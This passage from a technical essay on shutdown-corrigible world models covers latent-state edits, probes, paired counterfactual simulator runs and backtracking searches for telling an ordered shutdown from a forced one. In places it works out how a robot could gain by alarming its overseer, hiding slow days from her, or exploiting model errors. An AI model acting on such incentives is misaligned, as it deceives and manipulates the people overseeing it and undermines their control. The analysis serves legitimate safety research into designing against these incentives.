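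If the order's share of the state moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.917 at each step, a clean edit contains 0.52 of an order after 8 steps and 0.75 after 16, the length of Dreamer's imagined rollouts. The rate of a tenth is only illustrative, and at a rate of a hundredth the share after 16 steps would be about 0.14.

Dreamer-type models do seem to return to familiar states in other circumstances. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained such models on four simulated control tasks and started rollouts from the states where the models were least certain. In plots of the latent state, the rollouts moved towards regions that the training data covered well, though Berger and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. A group of networks trained to predict the next latent state soon made similar predictions, which normally indicates that a prediction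 is reliable, yet the predicted body positions kept getting further from those in the simulator. The study didn't edit any states, so its unfamiliar states differed from the state of a robot stopped without an order. If drift does occur after an edit, though, the results suggest that the usual measure of uncertainty wouldn't detect it.

In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) edited the memory of a small DreamerV3 and measured how long the change lasted. The edit removed a direction that tracks how badly the model has predicted recently. The effect on a readout of that direction fell to 81% of its original size after one step, 60% after five and 50% after ten. Replacing the component along that direction with a real value from another episode gave a similar decline. An edit to a latent state can therefore fade within the length of a rollout. But a record of recent errors should fade as the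 errors get older, and Aadithiyan found that the decline roughly matched this. The experiment doesn't show whether the model, after an edit, goes back to representing the cause that usually accompanies the edited state.

The edit may last, because a recurrent memory can store a fact for a long time if the fact helps prediction, and knowing whether an order came helps predict what the overseer does next. With 100,000 episodes instead of 1,000, the training data would include about 900 faults, which may be enough for the model to learn what happens in such episodes. Shutdowns decided by coin flip would also help, because they would make "shut down, no order" a common state.

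### Telling the readings apart

Three measurements can show which counterfactual an edit computes. The table gives the expected results when the robot was running, the overseer had given no order, and the model is otherwise accurate.

| How the engineer forces the shutdown | Order decoded right after the edit | Imagined overseer later on | Compared with a simulator that forces the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
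| Sets the continue head to 0 | None | Watches a working robot | Differs, because the robot never stops |
| Feeds in an image of a stopped robot | As likely as the history makes it | Usually acts as if she gave an order | Differs wherever the model infers an order |
| Adds a vector from ordinary records | 0.917 of an order | Acts as if she gave an order | Differs |
| Adds a vector from coin-decided shutdowns | None | Comes to see what is wrong | Matches, unless the state drifts |

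The engineer trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the latent state and predicts whether the overseer has given an order, and applies it before and after the edit. The comparison needs a control because any large change to the state might disturb the probe. Aadithiyan used 50 random directions of the same size, which barely changed the readout on average. Repeating the measurement at each step of the rollout would also reveal drift.

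A probe trained on ordinary records has the same flaw as the vector. One that only detected shutdowns would be right about orders in 991 of the 1,000 episodes, but it would report an order even after a clean edit. The probe should therefore learn from episodes in which an order or a shutdown occurs without the other. The probe may also miss an order that the model represents in a form the probe can't read. The direction that Aadithiyan studied was almost perpendicular to the 50 directions in which the memory varied most, so a search limited to those 50 would have missed it.

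A correct reading also doesn't show how the model uses the information. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four working versions of a model on a task in which an agent pushes an object. Probes recovered the object's state and other quantities about equally well from all four, with scores that differed by less than 0.03 (1 is perfect), but success at the task ranged from 49% to 93%.

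The imagined overseer's behavior after a forced shutdown shows whether the model represents her as having ordered it. Suppose she walks over to the robot after 90% of faults but only 10% of ordered stops. If she walks over in about 90% of the edited rollouts, the model represents the shutdown as one she didn't order. If she does so in about 10%, the edit has changed her decision, and the model represents her as having ordered the stop.

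Intermediate figures are hard to interpret because they could mean that the edit wrote in part of an order, that the state drifted during some of the rollouts, or that the model was trained on too few faults to predict her response. The measurement fails completely if she behaves the same way after both kinds of shutdown or stays out of the camera's view. It can also mislead if she would give an order after finding the robot stopped, for instance to keep it off until a technician arrives. The model would then be right to predict an order, but as an effect of the shutdown rather than its cause.

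The rollout may also be wrong. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the world models of five agents, including DreamerV3, and inspected their rollouts. They saw balls vanish, reverse direction for no reason and bounce incorrectly off paddles, even though most of these agents played well. If an overseer fails to appear in a rollout, that may be the same kind of error.

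The most direct test uses a simulator in which the engineer can cut the robot's motors without changing the overseer's decision. The engineer starts the simulator and the world model from the same history and checks whether the edited rollout agrees with the simulated future. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes paired simulator runs that share their state, history and random noise, so that any difference comes from the intervention.

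A mismatch could come from ordinary prediction errors, so the engineer needs to know how well the unedited model agrees with the simulator. The engineer can also run the simulator again from the same history, this time with the overseer ordering the stop. If the edited rollout is closer to this second future than to the one with the forced shutdown, the edit is backtracking. The test is informative only for histories where the two futures differ noticeably.

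Agreement with the simulator doesn't prove that the edit is right, either. In one of *Do-JEPA*'s tests on artificial data, the model with the smallest errors in predicting both the future and the effects of actions did not represent where an action enters. Similarly, the images could match even if the edit changed the order as well as the shutdown, because the difference might not be visible yet. The simulator also needs an overseer, and a scripted one may react quite differently from a person to a button that doesn't work or an unexplained stop. The engineer can check only some histories, while a planning robot may search for those in which the model's errors are to its advantage.

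Nobody appears to have published any of these measurements for a shutdown variable. In the closest experiment, Liu and Chen (2026) edited the velocity of a simulated object once and compared the rollout with a simulator run that shared its history (*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*).

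## Velocity edits in a recurrent model of colliding objects

In Liu and Chen's deterministic simulator, two discs slide around a square arena and bounce off the walls and each other. Eight numbers describe the discs at any moment, namely the horizontal and vertical components of each disc's position and velocity. The world model keeps a latent state of 192 numbers. In the main test, the model receives slightly noisy readings of the eight physical numbers at steps 0 to 4, none at steps 5 and 6, and one more at step 7, when the edit happens.

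The examples are pairs of runs with the same motion and sensor noise before step 7. In the first run, the discs continue undisturbed. In the second, the simulator changes one velocity component of one disc at step 7 by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in either direction, then continues the simulation. A typical velocity component has a magnitude of about 0.3, so the largest change can nearly double or stop it. Nothing else changes at step 7, though the disc may later hit something it would have missed. Liu and Chen asked whether one edit to the latent state from the first run could make the model predict the second.

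### Building the edit from pairs

To find out what such an edit should look like, Liu and Chen ran the model on both halves of 1,024 pairs. For the second run, they passed the changed reading at step 7 through the model's normal update. They then subtracted the first run's latent state from the second's, which gave 1,024 differences of 192 numbers each. The shutdown vector came from averages over separate episodes, so it also reflected orders and slow days. Here, both runs in a pair have the same past, so the subtraction cancels whatever they have in common.

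Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that best account for all these differences. The first direction captures as much of the differences' total squared length as any single direction can, the second captures as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. An edit of rank r uses the first r directions.

The engineer still has to decide how far to move along each direction. Liu and Chen used an affine map, which is a weighted sum plus a constant:

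c = W·x + b, and the edited state is z + U·c.

Here z is the latent state from the first run, the columns of U are the directions, and c holds the distance to move along each one. The input x has twelve numbers: four for the requested velocity change and eight for the discs' current positions and velocities. At rank 4, W and b together have only 52 numbers, which Liu and Chen fitted on the same 1,024 pairs. Unlike the shutdown vector, this edit depends on the situation as well as the request. In a test, the map never receives the latent state of the second run, but it does receive the exact physical state from the simulator, which a warehouse engineer would not have.

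### One edit and twelve steps

After the edit, the model predicts twelve steps without readings or further edits. A rollout passes if its errors stay within fixed limits on five measures: the requested velocity, quantities such as the distance between the discs, the path over the twelve steps, the coordinates the edit should not change, and agreement with the laws of motion. A model must pass at least 80% of cases in each of two test sets. In one set, there is no contact during the twelve steps. In the other, the unedited run includes a contact and the velocity change alters what follows.

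Liu and Chen tried ranks from 1 to 32 on three models. Ranks 1 and 2 failed, and rank 4 was the smallest tested rank at which at least two models passed both sets. They then stopped changing the procedure, trained three new models and required two of them to pass.

| New model | Cases passed, no contact | Cases passed, with contact | Passes both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.914 | Yes |
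| 2 | 1.000 | 0.922 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.711 | 0.973 | No |

Random edits of the same size passed in none of the three new models. The third model's failure seems to come from the edit, since the new models each passed at least 92% of cases in both sets when Liu and Chen gave them the changed reading directly.

The pass rates overstate how well the edits work because the limits are loose. In the set without contact, the edited velocity can be off by about 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the component, and still pass. Two of the three sizes of change are smaller than that. A model that did not apply a requested change of 0.132 but was otherwise perfect would also have an average path error of only about 0.2 on Liu and Chen's scale, below the limit of 0.29. Meeting the 80% requirement may therefore depend mainly on the largest changes. This makes the control with no edit especially important, and its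 result was what their criteria required.

The edit also worked in conditions outside those used for fitting. Directions and weights fitted at step 7 still met the two-out-of-three rule at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. The map was fitted only on requests to change one velocity component. When Liu and Chen requested changes to both components of a disc's velocity, the typical model passed 90% of cases, compared with 97% when it received the changed reading.

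Half of each model's training runs contained a sudden velocity change. Liu and Chen also trained models on unedited runs alone. Given readings with both components changed, those models passed 88% of cases, compared with 96% for the models trained with single changes, and their predictions were less accurate at the end of the rollout. Liu and Chen did not build rank-4 edits for the models trained on unedited runs. A log of ordinary warehouse episodes resembles those runs, so the case most relevant to a shutdown edit remains untested.

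### When a rollout passes without an edit

Liu and Chen also tried to edit position. They moved one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 along one axis and left all velocities unchanged. The edited rollouts passed in all three models at every size, but so did rollouts with no edit or a random one. The edit also failed the check that required it to do better than an edit aimed at the wrong disc. Liu and Chen therefore counted the position edits as a failure, but noted that the model may still encode position and that another edit might work.

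The loose limits probably explain this. If the limit for the edited velocity also applied to position, it would allow an error of at least 0.22, which is more than the largest shift. A model could then pass without responding to any request. An engineer could likewise mistake a failed shutdown edit for a successful one if the overseer behaves the same way whether or not she gave an order.

A large effect on the prediction isn't enough either. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* examined two models of Atari games: IRIS, which predicts an image as a sequence of 16 symbols, and DIAMOND, which generates images by removing noise. Linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, where 1 is perfect. For the ball's position in Pong, the R² was 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Shifting IRIS's internal state further along the probes'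 directions changed the next predicted symbols more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifts along the ball's.

But the study measured only how much the next prediction changed. It didn't check whether the ball moved where the shift should have put it, or run the model further to see what happened next. It also reported no random shifts for comparison, even though a large enough shift in almost any direction might change the output.

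A model that captures a variable accurately may still mispredict the effects of changing it. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested three trained versions of a world model on a simulated running cheetah. All three captured the variables of interest, but their predictions of an intervention's effects five steps later were less accurate than predicting no effect.

Liu and Chen's method has also done poorly in larger models so far. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it and nine other fitted editing methods in *RolloutFaith*, using three tasks for each of the world models DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. They let each model predict four steps without observations, applied one edit meant to correct its errors, and measured the accuracy of the next eight steps. Liu and Chen's method changed accuracy by between −0.10 and +1.09 percentage points. Replacing the edited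 part of the state with values computed from the real image improved accuracy in all nine combinations of model and task, by 0.92 to 10.76 points.

Useful corrections therefore existed, but the fitted methods mostly failed to find them. Yao and colleagues had little data, fitting each method on 15 to 36 events per task, whereas Liu and Chen had 1,024 matched pairs. Correcting a prediction error is also a different task from creating a requested counterfactual.

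### Where the edit goes

The four directions describe how a velocity change enters the model, but most of the response spreads to other dimensions of the latent state within one step. In a linear approximation that Liu and Chen fitted to one step of the model's dynamics, only 1.6% to 2.8% of the response to a change along the four directions remained within them.

Some of this follows from the model's layout. Of the 192 numbers, 160 form a recurrent memory, and the other 32 summarize the discs, with 16 numbers for each. As in Dreamer, the model updates the memory before it takes in a new reading, so the reading at step 7 can change only the summary at that step. The matched differences, and therefore the edit directions, are zero in all 160 memory numbers. One step later, the model uses the edited summary to update its memory and replaces the summary with a new one.

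DreamerV3 shows a similar pattern. Yao and colleagues edited its image summary but not its memory, and let it run for one step. They then restored either the summary or the memory to what it would have been without the edit. Most of the edit's later effect remained when they restored the summary but disappeared when they restored the memory. The effect of an edit can therefore depend on the memory one step later, even if the edit didn't change the memory directly.

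Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed the velocity edit through the rollout to see whether it kept any simple form. At each step of the unedited rollout, they calculated how a tiny change to any of the 192 numbers would affect all 192 at the next step. They then chained these calculations to work out where the dynamics would carry the original four directions.

In three models, the original directions accounted for 0.8% to 13.7% of the edit's squared size after one step, while the directions carried forward by the dynamics accounted for 86.9% to 97.4%. After twelve steps, the ranges were 1.4% to 10.6% and 87.8% to 98.3%, respectively. The edit was still close to four-dimensional, but the four dimensions changed at every step and depended on how the discs were moving.

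Chen and Liu also calculated what the edit should have become at a later step, added this carried-forward edit to the unedited state and let the model continue. Across nine models and both test sets, this typically recovered between 74% and 103% of the original edit's improvement. A figure above 100% means that the carried-forward edit brought the model closer to the reference future than the original edit did. Seven of the ten models passed the complete test. Of the remaining three, one had already failed a basic accuracy check, and two failed requirements that included comparisons with wrong or reversed edits.

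The pattern also appeared in a model with a different recurrent memory, an LSTM with a state of 384 numbers, where the edits needed six directions. Chen and Liu computed those edits from the latent state that the changed reading produces, which gave them an advantage over edits predicted from the request.

An engineer who looks for a shutdown edit only along its original direction could therefore conclude that it has faded when it has moved. In Aadithiyan's DreamerV3 result, the readout along an edited direction lost half its effect in ten steps. The edit may have partly disappeared, or it may have moved to directions that the readout didn't cover. A probe for the overseer's order would have to work at every step of the rollout, on both edited and ordinary states.

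The calculation for tiny changes can also be inaccurate for a whole edit. When Chen and Liu used it at step 7 to predict the full edit's effect on the next eight steps, the typical error ranged from 19% to 116% of the actual effect and was always larger in the test set with contacts. The simple sum that gave the contents of the shutdown vector might be inaccurate for the same reason if the rollout includes an abrupt event, such as an overseer cutting the power.

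### Which reading the velocity edit computes

The simulator's version of the second run is interventional. The disc's velocity jumps at step 7, and nothing before the jump changes. The simulator is deterministic, so the motion up to step 4 determines the discs' positions and velocities at step 7. No lawful past could therefore combine that motion with the new velocity.

A backtracking version would need a different past. Suppose a disc touches nothing during the first seven steps, and its velocity is 0.264 higher at step 7. With the laws intact, it must have moved that much faster all along. Each step lasts 0.25 units of time, so seven steps take 1.75 units. To reach the same place at step 7, the disc must have started 0.264 × 1.75 = 0.46 units further back, almost the width of a disc. The readings from steps 0 to 4 would have been different too.

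The reference latent state is harder to classify because it comes from the model's normal update. Feeding in a made-up image of a stopped robot uses the same kind of update, and that led the model to infer an order. The changed velocity could similarly lead a model to revise what it had stored about the discs' past. This can't happen in the 160 memory numbers at the moment of the edit, because the layout keeps them the same in both runs. But the 32 summary numbers might also hold information about the past, and the edit reaches the memory one step later.

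Liu and Chen's tests would not detect such a revision. All five measures concern step 7 or later, and none tests whether the edited state still contains the earlier path. The revision would not show up in later motion either, since that motion depends only on the eight physical numbers at step 7. A model whose state contained the disc's actual path would predict the same twelve steps as one whose state contained a false, faster path. Unlike the arena, the warehouse has an overseer whose decision affects what she does after the shutdown, so a revised past can change the future there.

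Suppose a launcher that the model can't observe sits under the arena. In one of every ten ordinary runs, it kicks a disc at step 7 and again five steps later. Like the overseer, the launcher causes the event and then acts again. In the interventional counterfactual, the disc's velocity jumps while the launcher stays idle, so there is no second kick.

If the model has trained only on ordinary runs, every sudden jump at step 7 in its training data came from the launcher. An accurate model that receives the changed reading will then predict a second kick. All 1,024 differences will contain the same inference, even though the runs in each pair share a history, because the launcher acts when they separate. The learned edit will therefore add a launcher kick along with the new velocity, and its counterfactual will be backtracking.

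Training on edited runs would weaken the inference. Suppose the training data contains 100 ordinary runs, ten of them with a kick, and 100 runs in which the simulator changes the velocity while the launcher is idle. The launcher then caused only ten of the 110 jumps. If the two kinds of jump look alike, an accurate model would give the second kick a probability of about 9% after a changed reading. Liu and Chen's comparison with the simulator could reveal the error in either model, because the second kick would fall within the twelve-step rollout.

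## Training on pairs of runs that differ only in the intervention

Liu and Chen used pairs of runs with a shared history to build their velocity edit for an already trained model. An engineer can also use such pairs to train the world model itself. *Do-JEPA*, by Hossein Resani and Javen Qinfeng Shi, does this for actions. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a world model that learns to predict the next latent state instead of the next image.

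### One moment, run twice

Resani and Shi save the full state of a simulator, including the state of its random-number generator, and run it forward twice. One run begins with an action a and the other with a reference action, usually doing nothing. All later actions and random events are the same in both. An encoder turns the two futures into latent states, and the effect of the action ℓ steps after the split at step t is

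Δz(t+ℓ) = z_a(t+ℓ) − z_ref(t+ℓ).

The model predicts both futures from the same history. Subtracting one from the other cancels any factor the two runs share if it only adds to the latent state, but not if it changes the action's effect.

The state has to be restored exactly. An early version restored the objects' positions but not the physics engine's record of their collisions, and repeated runs gave different results.

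The training uses several losses, some of which need a latent state with a separate part for each object:

- The effect loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true Δz.
- The support loss trains the model to route the action into whichever object responds in the first step.
- The propagation loss concerns links between objects. If one object starts to respond a step after another, the loss trains the model to open a link between them.
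- The invariance losses penalise predicted effects on objects that didn't respond. They also penalise any change in the predicted effect when only an irrelevant detail of the scene changes, such as a pattern around the edge of the image.

In the warehouse, a forced shutdown should change the motors first and then the overseer's later behaviour, but it should leave her earlier decision, among other things, unchanged.

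### Results with known causes

Resani and Shi first tested the method on an artificial system with four objects in a ring and three nuisance variables, which the action can't affect. The action pushes one object but doesn't specify which one, and the push travels around the ring. In the training data, a hidden cause makes the nuisance variables correlate with the action, much as orders correlate with shutdowns in the warehouse log. The test data reverse this correlation.

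A sparse mask is a common way to find where an action enters, and it makes the model send the action into as few variables as possible. The mask picked a single variable, but in every test case it was a nuisance variable. Adding the effect loss didn't help, because the model could send the action to the wrong variable and then pass its effect on to the right one. With the support loss added too, the model found the right object in 99.95% of cases. Resani and Shi changed a mask setting at the same time, so the support loss may not explain all of the improvement.

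They measured how reliably the model ranked links that a push had travelled along above the other links, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.624 without the propagation loss and 0.975 with it. In all three training runs, the four strongest links were the four in the ring.

These labels depend on how often the model observes the system. When four stages of the push fell between two observations, the score for recovering direct links dropped from 0.999 to 0.337. An order could be mislabeled for the same reason. If the overseer reacts to a forced stop by ordering the robot to stay off, and does so before the next camera image, her new order will look like part of the intervention.

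### Results from images

In a test with images, Resani and Shi fine-tuned an existing model of a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, using 10,000 pairs. They trained a control model on the same images as separate examples, without the effect loss. The effect loss lowered the error in the predicted latent effect by 28.4%, from 0.213 to 0.153. Both models had the same data, so this gain must come from comparing the runs.

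The gain depended on which actions the pairs contained. On new pairs with randomly drawn actions, the error fell by only 11.2%, mostly in cases where the block hardly moved. When the block did move, the error in its predicted displacement was about 3% higher than the control's. When Resani and Shi trained and tested on natural sequences of expert actions, that error fell by 13.5%. Pairs that force shutdowns only in quiet aisles might therefore teach a model little about shutdowns in front of an alarmed overseer.

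The method can also make ordinary predictions worse. In a second task, where a robot finger pushes a block, models trained from scratch with the effect loss had about 20% lower effect error when the block's mass and friction changed, but their error in predicting what actually happened rose by 51% to 53%. Adding the effect loss to an already trained model avoided this increase but reduced effect error less, by about 13%.

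Further training on pairs also hurt planning, cutting the first model's success at pushing the T-shaped block from 94% to 54%. The control's success also fell, to 58%, so the effect loss was not the main cause. A small add-on to the frozen model left success unchanged at 94%.

### Pairs for a shutdown

No published model appears to have been trained this way for shutdown, but the same method applies. The engineer saves some states in which the overseer has just ordered a stop and others in which she hasn't. From each state, the simulator runs once with the robot's motors forced off and once with them forced to keep running.

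| Saved state | Shutdown forced on | Shutdown forced off |
|---|---|---|
| She has ordered a stop | The robot stops as she expects | The robot ignores her, and she cuts the power |
| She has not ordered a stop | The robot stops, and she comes to see why | The robot carries on as usual |

In the additive description of the latent state, an order contributes d and a shutdown contributes s. The difference between the runs is (m + d + s) − (m + d) = s in the top row and (m + s) − m = s in the bottom row. Neither difference contains d, whereas the vector from the ordinary log contained 0.917d.

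This assumes that the encoder represents the order correctly in all four futures. An encoder trained on the ordinary log may infer an order from the image of a stopped robot. If it assigns an order 50% probability in the bottom row, the "true" difference becomes s + 0.5d, and the effect loss trains the model to reproduce the mistake.

The engineer therefore needs a loss for the order itself. Let D be 1 if the simulator recorded an order before the split and 0 if it didn't. Let D_on and D_off be the values of D that a decoder reads from the latent states in the two runs. The extra loss is

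(D_on − D_off)² + (D_on − D)² + (D_off − D)².

The first term penalises any change in the decoded order. A model could minimise this term alone by discarding the order and always returning 0.1. The other two terms prevent this by tying the decoded values to what happened. The loss must also train the encoder, because otherwise it would conflict with the effect loss.

The decoder should read only orders given before the split, because a later order can be an effect of the shutdown. The same restriction should apply to other upstream facts, such as whether the day was slow.

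A general penalty on changes to the latent state would be a poor substitute. Resani and Shi tried one to keep irrelevant details of the scene from influencing predicted effects. Compared with the effect loss alone, it cut the influence of those details by about 46%, but raised the effect error by 7% to 15% and the ordinary prediction error by about a third. Two directions of the 192-dimensional latent state carried almost all the error in the decoded physical quantities, and a penalty spread over the whole state can miss such a small part. With a penalty on the decoded order, the network may learn to store the order where this decoder can't read it, so the engineer should check the finished model with a new probe.

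If the training works, the edit gives the interventional reading, with the incentives worked out earlier. The robot no longer gains by provoking its overseer, but it still gains 0.3 by hiding slow days if she cuts the power after a failed order. To avoid the failed order, the engineer could instead force the overseer to give the order in one run of each pair and withhold it in the other, and let the robot obey.

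### One particular occasion

Deciding some shutdowns in a real warehouse by coin flip also makes those shutdowns independent of orders, without a simulator. But it reveals only the average effect of stopping. Suppose that on days that look alike beforehand, the overseer visits the aisle half the time, whether or not the coin stops the robot. She may visit on the same days either way, or a stop may reverse her plans, so that she comes exactly when she would otherwise have stayed away. The records are identical in both cases, so if the robot stopped today and she came, they can't show whether she would have come anyway.

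*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no amount of such data can determine what would have happened under a different action without further assumptions. An engineer with a restorable simulator can find out by running the same day with and without the intervention. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs like these to train a model that takes the observed outcome as an input and predicts the outcome of another action under the same random events. A robot that has already shut down could use such a model to predict what would have happened if it had kept running.

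Kim and colleagues acknowledge that pairs can be unavailable in realistic environments, and propose a substitute. They train an ordinary model that generates outcomes from random noise, work back from an observed outcome to its noise, and generate again from that noise with a different action. But ordinary data don't determine which noise under one action corresponds to which under another. Any consistent matching keeps the learning signal correct on average, which is enough for their purpose of reducing the role of luck when an agent learns from its rewards. The choice of matching does matter for a correction term, because that term rewards the robot according to what would have happened on that particular day.

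*Counterfactual World Models* offers another way to do without pairs. It takes the observed outcome and adds the difference that an ordinary model predicts between the two actions:

estimated outcome under a′ = observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a).

Here μ is the model's average prediction. In four simulators, this let the model explain 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual, up from 38–46%. It works when the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and a current do, but fails when the action changes how strongly the disturbance affects the outcome.

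Stopping a robot does that. A slow day lowers a running robot's score by 6 points but doesn't change a stopped robot's score. Suppose a stopped robot scores 0, the model was trained on shutdowns decided by coin flips, and the order comes after the model's last observation, when it has no evidence yet that the day is slow. The formula gives 0 + 8.8 − 0 = 8.8 for "had I not shut down", although the true figure is 4. If a robot received 8.8 points after every ordered shutdown, its expected score would be 8.8 + 0.96q, where q is the probability that the overseer orders a stop on a slow day. That score rises with q, so the robot would again gain by alarming her.

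### The overseer in the simulator

Real deployments can't supply these pairs because nobody can return a person to the moment before a shutdown, and in a second attempt she would remember the first. Resani and Shi note that real trials share neither the exact state nor the noise. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) trains on simulated futures under freshly drawn actions, and it likewise presents this as a controlled test rather than a method for ordinary video.

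Existing shutdown simulators are easy to restore but have no overseer who makes decisions, so a model trained on them would have no decision to preserve. In the off-switch test of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent that crosses a certain square has a 50% chance of being stopped. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a scripted "human" walks in circles and interrupts the agent whenever that route passes over a red button.

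A language model could play the overseer, and the engineer could restore her by saving the conversation and the random seed, but it is difficult to make her behave like a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and tended to change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user.

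Those studies gave people a task to act out, whereas Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real sales conversations, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient barely narrowed the gap between buyers and non-buyers, and mostly made simulated buyers less willing than real ones.

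Customers aren't overseers, but reluctance to object is a serious flaw in an overseer, whose job is to say stop. Suppose a simulated overseer cuts the power half as often after a failed order as a real one would. Hiding slow days then gains the robot 0.15 over behaving plainly, instead of 0.3. A test in this simulator would underestimate the robot's incentive to deceive people, and that incentive would grow once the model learned from real overseers.

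### Whether video models change only what they should

A video model trained on recordings of real warehouses might remove the need to write an overseer by hand. The engineer could run the model twice from the same starting image and random seed, changing only whether the robot stops. The pair would be useful only if the model changed what the stop affects and nothing else.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested this ability in nine openly available video models in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026). They built 50 simulated scenes of chain reactions, such as rows of dominoes, and made 2,832 variants by removing, moving or resizing an object or changing its mass. For 225 of these variants, each model generated a video of the original scene and one of the variant from a first image and a short description, with the same random seed for both. The simulator supplied the correct pair of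 videos.

Li and colleagues compared where motion occurred. Their Effect score measures how well the areas where motion starts or stops because of the change overlap with the correct areas. Their Preserve score does the same for motion that should occur in both videos. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Change to the scene | Pairs | Best Effect score of any model | Best Preserve score of any model |
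|---|---|---|---|
| Object removed | 50 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| Object moved | 50 | 0.053 | 0.29 |
| Object resized | 50 | 0.055 | 0.30 |
| Mass changed | 75 | 0.036 | 0.27 |

The low Preserve scores are probably due more to generally poor prediction than to changes spreading too far. Even on the original scenes alone, the overlap between the best model's motion and the correct areas was only 0.312. In 84.4% of the 90 audited videos, the first failure was a basic one, in which the scene lost its consistency or an expected event didn't happen.

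Individual pairs show more clearly how a model can fail to reflect an intervention. In one, moving a domino should have stopped the chain reaction before a fork, but most of the dominoes beyond the gap fell in both generated videos. In another, changing a barrel's mass should have made it settle on the other side, but it rocked in nearly the same way in both videos. *What-If World* (2026) also uses paired prompts that differ in one physical variable, so such tests are becoming more common.

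The videos of Li and colleagues begin with the scene already changed, so they contain no earlier events for a model to rewrite. To test shutdown, the model would have to receive several images from before the stop, with the overseer in view, and Preserve would have to cover her decision as well as the motion. Her later behaviour would also have to differ between the two runs. If a video model showed her reacting the same way to a stopped robot and a running one, just as the dominoes fell whether or not there was a gap, the effect loss would train the world model to predict that a shutdown makes no difference to her.

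## Searching the latent space for a world in which shutdown had a cause

Training on paired runs gives the world model examples of shutdowns that happen without an order. An engineer who has only the ordinary log could instead backtrack deliberately, by searching for a shutdown like those in the log along with whatever usually causes one.

### The nearest background that gives the outcome

In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Klaus-Rudolf Kladny and colleagues do this for causal models made of neural networks. The engineer must know the causal graph. Each variable has its own network, which computes it from its causes and one background variable. The networks must be at least approximately invertible so that the facts determine every background variable.

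Let u be the actual background and u′ a candidate for the imagined one. The search minimises

Σ kᵢ(u′ᵢ − uᵢ)², subject to F(u′) = x*.

Here F runs the unchanged networks and returns the variable of interest, x* is the value we want it to have, and a larger weight kᵢ penalizes changes to background variable i more heavily. In practice, Kladny and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, λ(F(u′) − x*)², usually with λ = 1,000. To find the single most probable alternative, they approximate F with a linear function, solve for the best u′, and repeat from there, typically for about five rounds.

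A second version returns a range of alternatives. It takes many small steps that reduce the same loss and adds random noise to each. Over time it visits each background with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss rises.

The first test of the method used images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause greater brightness. To brighten a digit, backtracking also thickened it. Intervention left the thickness unchanged and produced thin, bright digits unlike those in the data. Raising the weight on thickness's background variable moved the backtracking result towards the interventional one. The two methods gave the same result for changes to thickness, which has no causes in the model.

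They then put 500 random questions about age, gender, beards and baldness to models of celebrity photographs. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Method | Change in background variables | Change in visible attributes | Implausibility of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 0.498 | 0.611 | 0.301 |
| Intervention | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.374 |
| Backtracking with a wrong causal graph | 0.504 | 0.690 | 0.311 |
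| Search in a latent space without a causal graph | 1.286 | 0.852 | 0.153 |

The first column favours backtracking by design, since it measures what the method minimises. Even so, backtracking's lead over intervention almost disappears when distances are absolute instead of squared (0.310 against 0.314). Its better plausibility score is more informative, but it shows only that the imagined people look more typical. Nobody can check the answers directly, because no photograph exists of what a person would have looked like.

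### Her decision, her reasons or the slipping crate

When the search is applied to a shutdown, the weights determine how much of the past it changes. Suppose that the worse a crate slips, the more the overseer worries, and the more she worries, the more firmly she signals a stop. The robot shuts down when its internal stop signal is strong enough. Each quantity equals the previous one plus its own background variation, and the internal signal has to rise by 1. The search measures each background change in standard deviations, so each source of variation contributes to the rise in proportion to its variance divided by its weight.

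| Search | Change in the slip | Change in her worry | Change in her order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources vary equally, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Robot's own variation ten times smaller, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Same robot, weight 100 on all but her decision | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Same robot, weight 100 on all but her worry | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Same robot, weight 100 on all but the slip | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
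| Same robot, weight 10,000 on all three upstream sources | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The second row uses the default weights of Kladny and colleagues. When the robot is reliable, nearly all of the change comes through the overseer's order, although nobody specified that the search should change it. In the third row, the overseer orders a stop without being any more worried. In the fifth, her temperament is unchanged, but she has seen a worse accident.

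The last row comes close to a forced shutdown. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that in an invertible model, backtracking can always reproduce the interventional answer with suitable background values. But here those values include a fault in the robot 9.7 standard deviations from normal. The log would contain no similar fault, so the network would have to extrapolate.

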